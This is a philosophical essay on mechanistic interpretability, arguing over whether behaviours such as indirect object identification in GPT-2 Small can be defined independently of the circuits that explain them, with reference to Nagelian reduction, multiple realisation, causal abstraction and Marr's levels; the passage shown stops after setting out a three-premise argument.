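# Can the behaviours that neural network circuits explain be defined independently of the circuits?

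## Circuits, and how a behaviour enters their definition

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think is responsible for one thing the network does. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks by working out the computations inside them. Nobody writes these computations by hand. They result from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs improve, so a network can work without anyone knowing quite how. Researchers have looked for the circuits behind fairly simple abilities of language models, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text or choosing a singular verb for a singular subject.

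Every search for a circuit starts from a behaviour, which a researcher specifies by writing a set of prompts with correct answers (a task dataset) and choosing a score. The dataset and score stand in for a behavioural category, a class of input-output episodes that the researcher treats as one thing to explain, such as "indirect object identification" or "refusal". Whether anyone can fix such categories without looking at the circuits depends a good deal on what "fix" means, and to see why, one needs to know how researchers find a circuit.

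### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. These lists make up the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each position up to the current one and adding a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. An MLP block applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

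In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer l as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1)) + MLP_l(h'_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and h'_l is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their outputs. Because components only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original input plus the outputs of all earlier components. The input to each component is therefore a sum with one term per predecessor, and researchers can treat each term as a separate connection. This gives the computation graph, in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that takes in its output. GPT-2 Small, the model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards,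 but its graph still has thousands of edges.

A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges. Its mechanism is the computation it carries out. The two terms are distinct because different circuits may implement the same mechanism.

### Taking parts away

In ablation, a researcher removes a component and looks at the network's output to learn whether the component matters. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Activation patching (or resample ablation) replaces it with the component's output on another prompt.

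Setting a component's output to zero can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the output's usual level. Replacing the output with a mean or a patched value removes only the information that varies across the prompts used, and keeps whatever is constant across them, such as the general grammar of the sentence.

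*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses subject-verb agreement as an example. The "clean" prompt is "The book on the table" and the "corrupted" prompt is "The books on the table". The score is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives a single head the value it had on the corrupted prompt. If the score falls sharply, that head was carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The same can be done to a single edge, so that only one receiving component gets the altered value.

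Patching every edge in turn takes one run of the model per edge. A method by the name of ACDC does roughly this, working backwards from the output and dropping each edge whose patching changes the score by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching is a cheaper substitute. It estimates the effect of patching an edge from a gradient, which is the rate at which the task score changes as the activation on that edge changes:

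attribution score ≈ gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give scores for all edges. These scores are estimates that assume the network responds linearly, which it does not. A refinement, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. But Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG's scores can still rank two branches of a simple sum in the wrong order.

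To turn scores into a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts in the dataset and rank the edges. They commonly keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of performance on fresh test prompts, usually 80 per cent or more of the full model's, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Others fix the number of edges in advance. Either way, the averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation, and Rai and colleagues point out that no step in the procedure tests whether that is true.

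### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the best-known circuit in a language model. The study is old for the field, but later work keeps returning to it, and it shows each part of a circuit's definition in its simplest form.

The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, all one token long. The giver is the first person mentioned in half of the arrangements and the second in the other half. The researchers chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm can solve it by finding the names, discarding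 the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

The main score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

For ablation, they made comparison prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the sentence has no single right completion. They averaged each head's activity over these prompts, separately for each template to keep the grammar constant, and used the averages as replacement values. A name repeats in every original prompt, so averages over those prompts would have preserved the fact of repetition, and the replacement values would still have supplied part of the information needed for the task.

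Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it made on a comparison prompt. Doing this for any of three late heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads put most of their attention weight on the right name and copied whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues then looked for the earlier heads that steer that attention, and for the heads that feed those. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

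| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route |
| Previous Token | 2 | Pass information one position forward for the Induction heads |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |
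| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the right answer |

They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the circuit consists of attention heads, with the rest of the network still in place.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the Backup heads. When they knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. They added eight of these Backup heads to the circuit, using a 2 per cent cut-off in effect size that they describe as arbitrary.

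With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which the paper reports as 87 per cent of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads was about equally faithful, so faithfulness does not single out one subgraph. The paper therefore adds a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Random removals produced small gaps between the two, but a deliberate search for damaging removals found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The paper reports that its circuit fails the hardest tests.

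### The faithfulness formula

The 87 per cent is a plain ratio, the circuit's score over the model's. Much later work, including that of Rai and colleagues, uses a normalised version:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. The function m is the average task score, usually a logit difference.

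In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0. Patching every component with its value from a comparison prompt on which the other name is correct makes the model favour the wrong name and score −3.0. The circuit scores 2.6 when everything outside it is patched in this way. Then f = (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the difference in score between the fully patched model and the full model. The plain ratio is only 2.6 / 4.0 = 0.65, so if circuits are accepted at 80 per cent, this one passes under the first formula but not under the plain ratio.

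f can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model, which may happen when the circuit omits components that work against the right answer. It drops below 0 when the circuit scores lower than the empty baseline.

### What has to come first

Computing f requires choosing a model, a set of prompts, a score, an ablation method and a rule about size, and each choice can change the result.

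The circuit for a behaviour can differ between models. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium and again found a few heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names as the Name Movers do.

Less obviously, saying that GPT-2 Small "can do IOI" does not identify a behaviour unless the report also says how success is scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy on IOI as about 80 per cent, while Wang and colleagues give 99.3 per cent. The two figures probably differ because they measure different things, perhaps on somewhat different prompts. Wang and colleagues checked only whether "Mary" outscores "John". A model can pass that test while ranking a third word above both, and the average probability of the right name in their data was 49 per cent.

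Earlier work had found that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits for new prompts sampled from the same templates, even though the prompts look interchangeable. Wu and colleagues devised their own scoring method partly to reduce this variation.

Ablation poses the most serious problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including the granularity of the graph, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and what value to substitute for the ablated activation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Even within the IOI study, the methods differed: the search patched paths, while the evaluation ablated whole heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform "depends on the ablation used to test it". The IOI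 case shows how this could be so. Under mean ablation, the averages still supply the grammar of the template, so the circuit only has to pick the name. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also produce whatever the averages had been supplying.

The last choice is the circuit's size. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, or the area between the curve and the line f = 1. This works well for its purpose of comparing methods, but it does not determine which of the many nested subgraphs is the circuit for IOI.

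Some authors define a circuit's faithfulness only relative to a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a task as a dataset paired with a score function, and writes faithfulness with the task as a subscript. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list task definition as the first step of circuit discovery. They call it a "concept-based step" because it depends on how human researchers define the task. The later steps all depend on that definition.

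The search for the circuit behind a single prompt is a partial exception. Barez and colleagues distinguish it from the search for task-level circuits. The researcher traces how the model arrived at one output, which requires no dataset and no decision about which prompts belong together. But the researcher must still choose which output to explain, and the resulting circuit explains only that episode. To say anything about how the model identifies indirect objects in general, the researcher has to group episodes, and must therefore decide which ones belong together.

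### Three senses of independence

So circuits depend on behavioural categories, but this does not imply that the categories are independent of circuits. "Independent" can mean at least three things here.

A category is defined independently if one can state it without mentioning the network's internals. IOI easily meets this standard, because a linguist who had never heard of attention could have written the dataset's templates, and the logit difference refers only to outputs. A hunch about the mechanism can explain why somebody picked a category without becoming part of its definition. Wang and colleagues, for example, picked IOI partly because they could see an algorithm for it. Sharkey and colleagues fairly complain that researchers tend to study tasks that are simple to analyse, but this complaint is about which categories get attention.

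The point about ablation is a little harder to dismiss. If the method of ablation partly determines the task, then the prompts and score alone do not fully describe what the circuit explains. For mean ablation and patching, one can probably complete the description in behavioural terms by including the comparison prompts, which are also text. The behaviour is then picking the right name, as opposed to what the model does when no name repeats. It is less clear what the matching description would be for zero ablation. I would not put much weight on this, and nobody seems to dispute that a definition like the one for IOI is possible.

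Independence of evidence is a stronger requirement, that behavioural evidence alone can show that the members of the category belong together. The 99.3 per cent figure shows only that GPT-2 Small reliably ranks the right name first on these templates. IOI could still be one behaviour, several behaviours that happen to have the same right answers, or an arbitrary part of some broader habit with repeated names. More behavioural tests might decide between these possibilities, by looking at which errors occur together or how performance changes with the wording, or we might have to examine the model's internals.

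The boundaries of a behavioural category are independent if, once drawn from behaviour, they hold whatever anyone later finds inside the network. A good test case comes from Wang and colleagues, who knew that the circuit works by detecting repetition and wrote prompts in which both names repeat. In one, John and Mary visit a store, a separate sentence says that Mary had a good day, and John then hands some milk to a person whom the model has to name. On such prompts the average logit difference fell from about 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, one could have found such prompts without the circuit. If English grammar defines indirect object identification (IOI), these prompts are still examples of it and the model is just worse at them, but they fall outside the task if the original 15 templates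 define it. Someone who defines the task by its mechanism would first want to know whether the model runs the same computation on them, and might split the category if it doesn't. The choice of definition matters in practice because later work found that the model can use several circuits on IOI prompts.

One can consistently accept independence of definition and reject the other two, and the current dispute is over those two. This dispute bears directly on whether circuits can reduce behaviours to something lower-level. Such a reduction needs a bridge law, which is a statement linking a behavioural term to circuit terms, and the behavioural term must not change its meaning whenever the circuit changes.

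## What Nagel's account of reduction requires, and what circuit research supplies

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He treats reduction as a kind of explanation, in which the theory of one science explains the laws of another. He calls the science whose laws need explaining "secondary" and the one that explains them "primary". For language models, the secondary science would describe how models respond to prompts, and the primary science would describe their components, connections and activations.

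Some reductions are easy because the two sciences share a vocabulary. Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies without any new concept. Nagel cares about the harder cases, in which the secondary science uses a term that the primary science lacks. Thermodynamics uses the term "temperature", for instance, but the basic postulates of mechanics include only notions such as mass, position and velocity. Logical technicalities aside, a valid argument cannot have a term in its conclusion that is absent from its premises, so mechanics alone cannot yield a law about temperature.

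Nagel therefore sets two conditions. Connectability requires additional assumptions, which later philosophers call bridge laws, that link each missing term to terms of the primary science. Derivability requires that the laws of the secondary science follow logically from the primary theory and the bridge laws. Bridge laws can satisfy connectability but not derivability, for instance if they run in only one direction ("if B, then A", but not the reverse).

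### From molecules to the gas law

Nagel's main example is the Boyle-Charles law for ideal gases, which in modern notation is pV = NkT, where p is pressure, V is volume, N is the number of molecules, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is absolute temperature. Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* gives the derivation in more detail than Nagel does.

The kinetic theory treats the gas as N small elastic particles of mass m that obey Newton's laws. A molecule that bounces off a wall pushes on it. Faster molecules push harder and also return sooner, so the pressure depends on the square of their velocity. Write v_x for a molecule's velocity towards the wall and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over all molecules. Then:

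p = (mN/V) ⟨v_x²⟩

If no direction is special, ⟨v_x²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. A molecule's kinetic energy E is mv²/2, which means that m⟨v²⟩ equals 2⟨E⟩. Substituting both gives:

pV = (2/3) N ⟨E⟩

This is still pure mechanics, plus some assumptions about what gases are like. Temperature enters only through the bridge law:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2) kT

It follows that pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT, which is the law to be derived.

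Nagel considers three things the bridge law might be. It could be a logical truth about what "temperature" means, but he rules this out because people can understand that a glass of milk is at 10 degrees without knowing anything about molecules. It could also be a convention that gives the theoretical notion of molecular energy experimental meaning, or it could be a factual hypothesis. He thinks the choice between these two depends on how one presents the theory. The law is a convention if temperature is the only way to determine molecular energy. It is a factual hypothesis if one can also calculate the energy from other data, such as measurements of viscosity or heat flow, because one can then test whether the energy is proportional to temperature.

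Tešić also gives a more direct reason to believe the bridge law, taken from Richard Feynman's lectures. Two bodies in contact eventually reach the same temperature. Two gases that push on a shared movable piston eventually reach the same mean kinetic energy. Temperature and mean kinetic energy therefore equalise under the same circumstances, as they should if one is proportional to the other.

### Why the terms need meanings of their own

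Nagel rejects the proposal to avoid a bridge law by defining temperature as mean kinetic energy. Anyone may redefine the word, but in the Boyle-Charles law it has its old sense, the sense tied to thermometers. A derivation that uses the new definition therefore yields a sentence that looks like the law but means something else. To derive the actual law, one must add that bodies with a temperature in the old sense also have the matching temperature in the new sense, and this addition is the bridge law. For Nagel, the expressions of a science "possess meanings that are fixed by its own procedures of explication", and a successful reduction leaves those meanings in place.

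The same holds for circuits. Suppose a researcher defines IOI as whatever the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small compute. "These heads perform IOI" is then true by definition and does not explain how the model completes sentences about Mary and John. To explain that, the researcher has to add that the model uses this computation when it completes such sentences, which again relies on a behavioural category. Nagel's account therefore seems to need a classification of behaviour that does not depend on circuits.

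Nagel's account clearly requires the behaviour to be defined independently of the circuit. Nagel adds that if the bridge law is a factual hypothesis, there must in principle be separate evidence for each of the two states it links. IOI easily meets this requirement, since anyone can check which name the model ranked higher without examining the model's internals. The requirement is much weaker than independence of evidence, which concerns whether the episodes belong together.

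Nagel's account does not require boundaries to be permanent. His example is a person who knows temperature only from mercury thermometers, and who cannot make sense of a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees because the thermometer would vaporise long before. Physicists extended the concept using laws about electrical resistance and thermocouples, so they drew the new boundary from further observations of the same large-scale kind. But Nagel also remarks that older textbooks treated electricity and magnetism as separate subjects, and that scientists often sort laws into fields according to what current theories can explain. Colin Klein's *Reduction without reductionism* (2009) defends the connectability condition and accepts that we must then judge explanatory power relative to the sciences as they stand at a particular time. Similarly, a bridge law for IOI would hold for IOI as the literature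 of a particular year defined it.

### Feyerabend's objection and the corrected theory

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) that a term gets its meaning from the theory in which it occurs, so its meaning changes when the theory changes, and no bridge law can link the old term to the new theory. He also pointed out that the new theory often contradicts the old one. Galileo held that falling bodies near the Earth accelerate at a constant rate, but according to Newton's theory the rate rises slightly as a body approaches the ground. A true theory cannot imply a false law, so strictly speaking Newton's theory does not imply Galileo's law.

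In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner repaired Nagel's account by deriving a corrected version of the old theory and requiring only that it closely resemble the original. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend a descendant of this model in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010). They argue that the supposed difficulties with Nagel's account either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions rather than refutations. Tešić describes their version as a procedure that starts by adding auxiliary assumptions to the primary theory and deriving a special version of it, such as pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩. One then uses bridge laws to translate this into the vocabulary of the secondary theory, and finally shows that the result is "strongly analogous" to the secondary theory's original laws. For the ideal gas, the last step is trivial because the translated law is the same as the original.

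A procedure this flexible could make reduction too easy, so Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues restrict it. The secondary theory must not follow from the auxiliary assumptions alone, and these assumptions must not be foreign to the primary theory's concepts. The corrected secondary theory must keep the essential terms of the original and be at least as accurate. They also allow partial reduction, in which only some of the secondary theory's laws follow. Their bridge laws are factual claims and may state mere correlations.

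The repair deals well with the contradiction between theories. It is less clear that it deals with shifting meanings, because it assumes that one can tell which terms are essential. The IOI study shows the difficulty. GPT-2 Small does much worse when both names recur, so a corrected law might be that the model favours the name that has not recurred, and that its margin shrinks when both have. This describes the model better than "it picks the indirect object", but it no longer contains the term "indirect object", so it may replace the category rather than correct it.

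*Babies Bathwater and Derivational Reduction* (1978) similarly argues that defenders who construct corrected versions of theories may be able to answer their critics only by giving up what was distinctive in the derivational account. This objection seems too harsh for physics, where a corrected law can come with a numerical estimate of the old law's error. It is stronger for behaviours, because there is no agreed measure of how similar two behavioural categories are.

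### Many realisations of one behaviour

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) raises a different problem, using the example of an economic law about monetary exchanges. People have exchanged money by handing over wampum or dollar bills and by signing cheques, and these events have nothing interesting in common physically. A bridge law for "monetary exchange" would therefore need a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or". Fodor accepts that such a list may exist. He denies that it picks out a kind that physics has laws about, so substituting it into the economic law does not give a law of physics.

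Jaegwon Kim gave the standard reply in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Reduction can be local, with one bridge law for each type of system, such as one for pain in humans and another for pain in some other species. Kim also argued that multiple realisation, which Fodor had used against reduction, casts doubt on the higher-level kinds themselves. Jade comprises two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the jade examined so far is jadeite, the samples are poor evidence about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor category for generalising from samples. By the same reasoning, if the realisations of pain have nothing in common, pain is not a good scientific kind either, and scientists should split it into narrower kinds.

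The gas example supports the local option. Its bridge law applies to ideal gases, and the relation between temperature and energy is different in solids and in radiation. Physicists still treated temperature as a single property, and they had independent reasons to do so, since a gas, a solid and radiation at the same temperature exchange no net heat.

The problem arises even for a single task, because the heads that matter for IOI in GPT-2 Medium do not all behave like those in GPT-2 Small. One response is to link the behaviour to a mechanism rather than to particular heads. Another is to accept local bridge laws of the form "in GPT-2 Small, on these prompts". A third, which David Lewis and Kim developed and *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* discusses, is to define the higher-level term by its causal role and then look for whatever fills that role in each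 system. None of these responses changes the definition of IOI.

A behavioural law can still be derived when different circuits produce the behaviour. If every IOI prompt activates either circuit 1 or circuit 2, and both give the right name, it follows that the model gives the right name on every IOI prompt. However, the derivation does not provide a single explanation for all the cases. Those who start from behaviour and those who start from mechanisms disagree mainly about whether that is a reason to split the category.

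Sticker (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the many-to-one relation in a preprint, *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*. Countless arrangements of molecules share a temperature, and he argues that someone has to choose to count them as the same, because the physics of molecules does not group them this way. "Choose" is probably too strong, because bodies in contact reach the same temperature, and this heavily constrains the choice. But he seems right that the lower-level theory does not supply the grouping by itself. People could justify the concept of temperature by regularities they observed without knowing about molecules, and it would help to know what the corresponding regularities are for a behaviour like IOI.

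### An attempted reduction of IOI

With these pieces, one can try to write out the reduction of IOI. The law to derive is that GPT-2 Small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the other name on prompts from the study's 15 templates. This is a statistical law, since it holds for 99.3 per cent of those prompts.

The circuit supplies the premises that some heads detect the repeated name, others steer the Name Movers away from it, and the Name Movers raise the logit of the name they attend to. It follows, more or less, that the name that occurs only once gets the higher logit. A statement about indirect objects also requires a bridge law, that on these prompts the indirect object is the name that occurs once. It also requires a definition of what it means for the model to pick a name, and the natural one is that the model gives that name the higher logit.

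The comparison with the gas is instructive.

| | Ideal gas | IOI in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Law to derive | pV = NkT | The indirect object outscores the other name |
| Primary theory | Newtonian mechanics of molecules | The network's equations and a description of its heads |
| Main bridge law | ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT | The indirect object is the name that occurs once |
| Source of the bridge law | A hypothesis with support from several kinds of data | The way the researchers wrote the templates |

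The bridge law for temperature is a discovery about nature, whereas the one for indirect objects is true because of how Wang and colleagues built their sentences. It fails for ordinary English, where either name may recur. The rule for picking a name is a convention and needs no evidence. Logits also belong to the description of the network as much as to that of its behaviour, so the output side hardly needs a bridge law.

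The derivation also has a hole in it. Apart from a normalisation step, the difference Δ between the two names' logits is a sum of direct contributions from all the components:

Δ = d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_n

The premises imply that the Name Movers' contributions are positive. But the Negative Name Movers contribute in the other direction, and so may components outside the circuit. Concluding that Δ is greater than zero therefore also requires the premise that the positive terms outweigh the negative ones. For example, if the Name Movers contributed +4.0, the Negative Name Movers −1.5 and everything else +1.0, Δ would be 3.5. If everything else contributed −3.0 instead, Δ would be −0.5, and the premises about the heads would still be true. Researchers supply this missing premise by measuring the contributions, or by ablating the rest of the network, on prompts from the same templates. They thus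 use the behaviour they want to derive as evidence for one of the premises.

One can derive the network's output completely by putting the tokens of a prompt into its equations and calculating the logits. This correctly predicts the output for every prompt, including the 0.7 per cent on which the model errs, but it does not refer to a circuit or explain in general why the model usually favours the right name. The circuit explanation is not yet a derivation. To make it one, someone would have to prove bounds on the contributions that hold for every prompt in the category, and measuring a sample does not prove them.

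### Does one accuracy figure amount to a theory?

Nagel sorts the statements of a science into theoretical postulates, experimental laws, observation statements and laws borrowed from other sciences. The 99.3 per cent figure summarises observations, but if it is read as a claim about all prompts from the templates, it is an experimental law with a very narrow range. Nagel's definition allows the secondary science, the one being reduced, to consist of experimental laws without any theory, so this law is enough to count as something to reduce.

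He does not think such a reduction would be worth much, though. If the Boyle-Charles law were the only thing that followed from the kinetic theory, he writes, most physicists would see little achievement in deriving it. The bridge law would then be an ad hoc assumption, supported only by the law it was brought in to derive. The reduction was important because it led to other results. By assuming that molecules have size and attract one another, physicists could derive van der Waals' law, which also fits non-ideal gases. They could also calculate the number of molecules in a litre of gas from thermal measurements, from Brownian motion and from the structure of crystals, and the results agreed.

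Even the standard example, the reduction of thermodynamics, is unfinished. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of the second law and judged them only partially successful, so it would be unreasonable to require more complete reductions from circuit research. But thermodynamics had several laws about temperature, each with its own evidence, before anyone reduced it. Equivalent laws for IOI might include how the model's margin changes with the distance between the names or the number of other people mentioned, and which other tasks fail when this one does.

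The strongest evidence of something similar is the test that repeats both names. As with van der Waals' law, knowledge of the mechanism led to a new fact about behaviour, but this is only one fact.

Nagel also warns against attempting reduction too soon. He suggests that a physicochemical theory of living things may do little for botany while botany mainly needs a systematic classification of plants. The warning may also apply to circuit research, since there is no accepted classification of what language models do. But it concerns research strategy, and it would no longer apply if studying circuits turned out to be a quick way to produce that classification.

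### Mechanisms without laws

Nagel's account may seem beside the point to people who study circuits, because few of them claim to derive laws. They want to know which parts do what. Philosophers call this mechanistic explanation, and the usual reference is Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they give rise to a phenomenon. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* applies this account to language models, and contrasts mechanistic explanations with those that subsume a phenomenon under a general law. The evidence for a mechanistic explanation comes from interventions, in which an experimenter changes one part and looks for a change in the phenomenon. Ablation is one such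 intervention, and neuroscientists do much the same when they inhibit a brain area.

This describes the IOI study better than the attempted reduction above does. The gap in the derivation matters less, because a mechanistic explanation can be good even if it doesn't logically imply the behaviour it explains. A cardiologist can explain how the heart pumps without proving from the properties of muscle cells that it must pump.

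Even so, the explanation is of some phenomenon. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend discovery strategies from the life sciences, including decomposition, which breaks a phenomenon down into sub-functions, and localisation, which assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. Researchers have to say what the phenomenon is before they can do either. One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image model that may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain. They could describe the error, a written word overriding the object in view, without mentioning neurons.

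In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Explanatory faithfulness still depends on a choice of task, because they define it over a distribution of input data that somebody has to choose. An explanation that matches the model on sentences about Mary and John may not match it on arithmetic.

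The mechanistic objection therefore removes the demand for laws and derivations, but researchers must still be able to say what they are explaining before they know the mechanism. The objection also allows them to revise that description later, so it does not support fixed boundaries around what is being explained.

### Causal abstraction as a bridge

Causal abstraction is the closest thing to a formal bridge law in this research. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and proposes an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The map passes the test if every intervention on the algorithm produces the same output as the matching intervention on the network.

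For IOI, the algorithm might have one variable, R, for the repeated name, and a rule to output the other name. Suppose John recurs in one prompt, so the answer is Mary, and Mary recurs in a second prompt with the same two names. Copying the value of R from the second prompt into the first changes the algorithm's answer from Mary to John. The experimenter then copies the activations that the map assigns to R from the network's run on the second prompt into its run on the first, and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

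The map links a term of the algorithm to states of the network, much as a bridge law links temperature to molecular energy. It also makes the claim testable, whereas labels such as "Duplicate Token head" allow only loose tests. But whether the claim holds depends on which maps are allowed. Researchers have mostly used linear maps because they hypothesise that networks encode features linearly, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require maps to be linear.

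In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues removed the restriction. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some map aligns any network with any algorithm for the task. Roughly stated, the assumptions are these:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input.
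- At every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The layers have enough room to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem also covers only interventions that use values arising from actual inputs. Informally, it holds because if the activations at a layer determine the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input and run the algorithm on it to find the value of R. When the experimenter changes R, the map only has to find activations from which the rest of the network produces the required answer, and the assumption about outputs guarantees that they exist. The map therefore runs the algorithm with almost no contribution from the network.

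An experiment by Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem, since it used networks that could not identify indirect objects. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on IOI in language models with random, untrained weights.

The result means that a bridge needs some justification besides its accuracy. It does not show that linear maps are uninformative, and it does not refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, because they ablated whole heads and did not train a flexible map. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also guard against unjustified bridges when they forbid auxiliary assumptions from which the secondary theory follows on its own. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, argues that philosophers writing about reduction in general have not justified the bridge laws and mathematical maps they rely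 on. He proposes to close this gap by defining a theory's quantities through their functional roles. For a circuit, that would mean showing that the activations assigned to R do what a record of the repeated name should do elsewhere in the network, and not only in the swaps used to fit the map.

The result also limits what a successful alignment can show about categories of behaviour. A researcher could mix sentences about Mary and John with questions about capital cities, write one algorithm that answers both, and call the mixture a behaviour. If the result's assumptions hold, an unrestricted map will align the network with that algorithm perfectly, so a perfect score does not distinguish this category from a better one.

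## The view that behaviour must be classified first

If alignment scores cannot pick out good behavioural categories, the evidence for those categories must come from elsewhere. One proposal is that researchers should get it by studying behaviour before they search for causes. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) defend this proposal for brains in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They complain that new tools for recording and controlling neurons have made behaviour an afterthought. They consider behavioural research "for the most part, epistemologically prior", meaning that to explain how an animal does something, researchers must first establish what it is doing and divide the task into component processes. They would still use interventions on neurons to test causal claims.

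Nagel required only that behavioural terms have meanings of their own. Krakauer and colleagues also think that behavioural evidence can show which categories are worth explaining.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the argument goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the rules it follows, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those rules. Marr thought the algorithm was much easier to work out from the problem than from the parts. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

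*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models. For IOI, the problem is to complete the sentence with the right name, the algorithm is to discard the repeated name, and the implementation is the 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked roughly in Marr's order, since they could see a possible algorithm before they looked for the heads.

The top level is harder to specify than this suggests, because stating the problem takes more than listing inputs and outputs. GPT-2 Small learned to predict the next token, and one could argue that this is the only problem it solves and that IOI is an arbitrary part of it. Marr's scheme explains why researchers need a statement of the problem but doesn't provide a way to decide which statement is right.

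### The argument in steps

The case for classifying behaviour first has three premises:

1. A component's function is its contribution to some behaviour of the whole system.
2. If researchers draw the behaviour badly, they will also draw the function badly.
3. More precise interventions on the components do not correct the mistake.

If all three hold, a sound classification of behaviour has to come before the search for causes.

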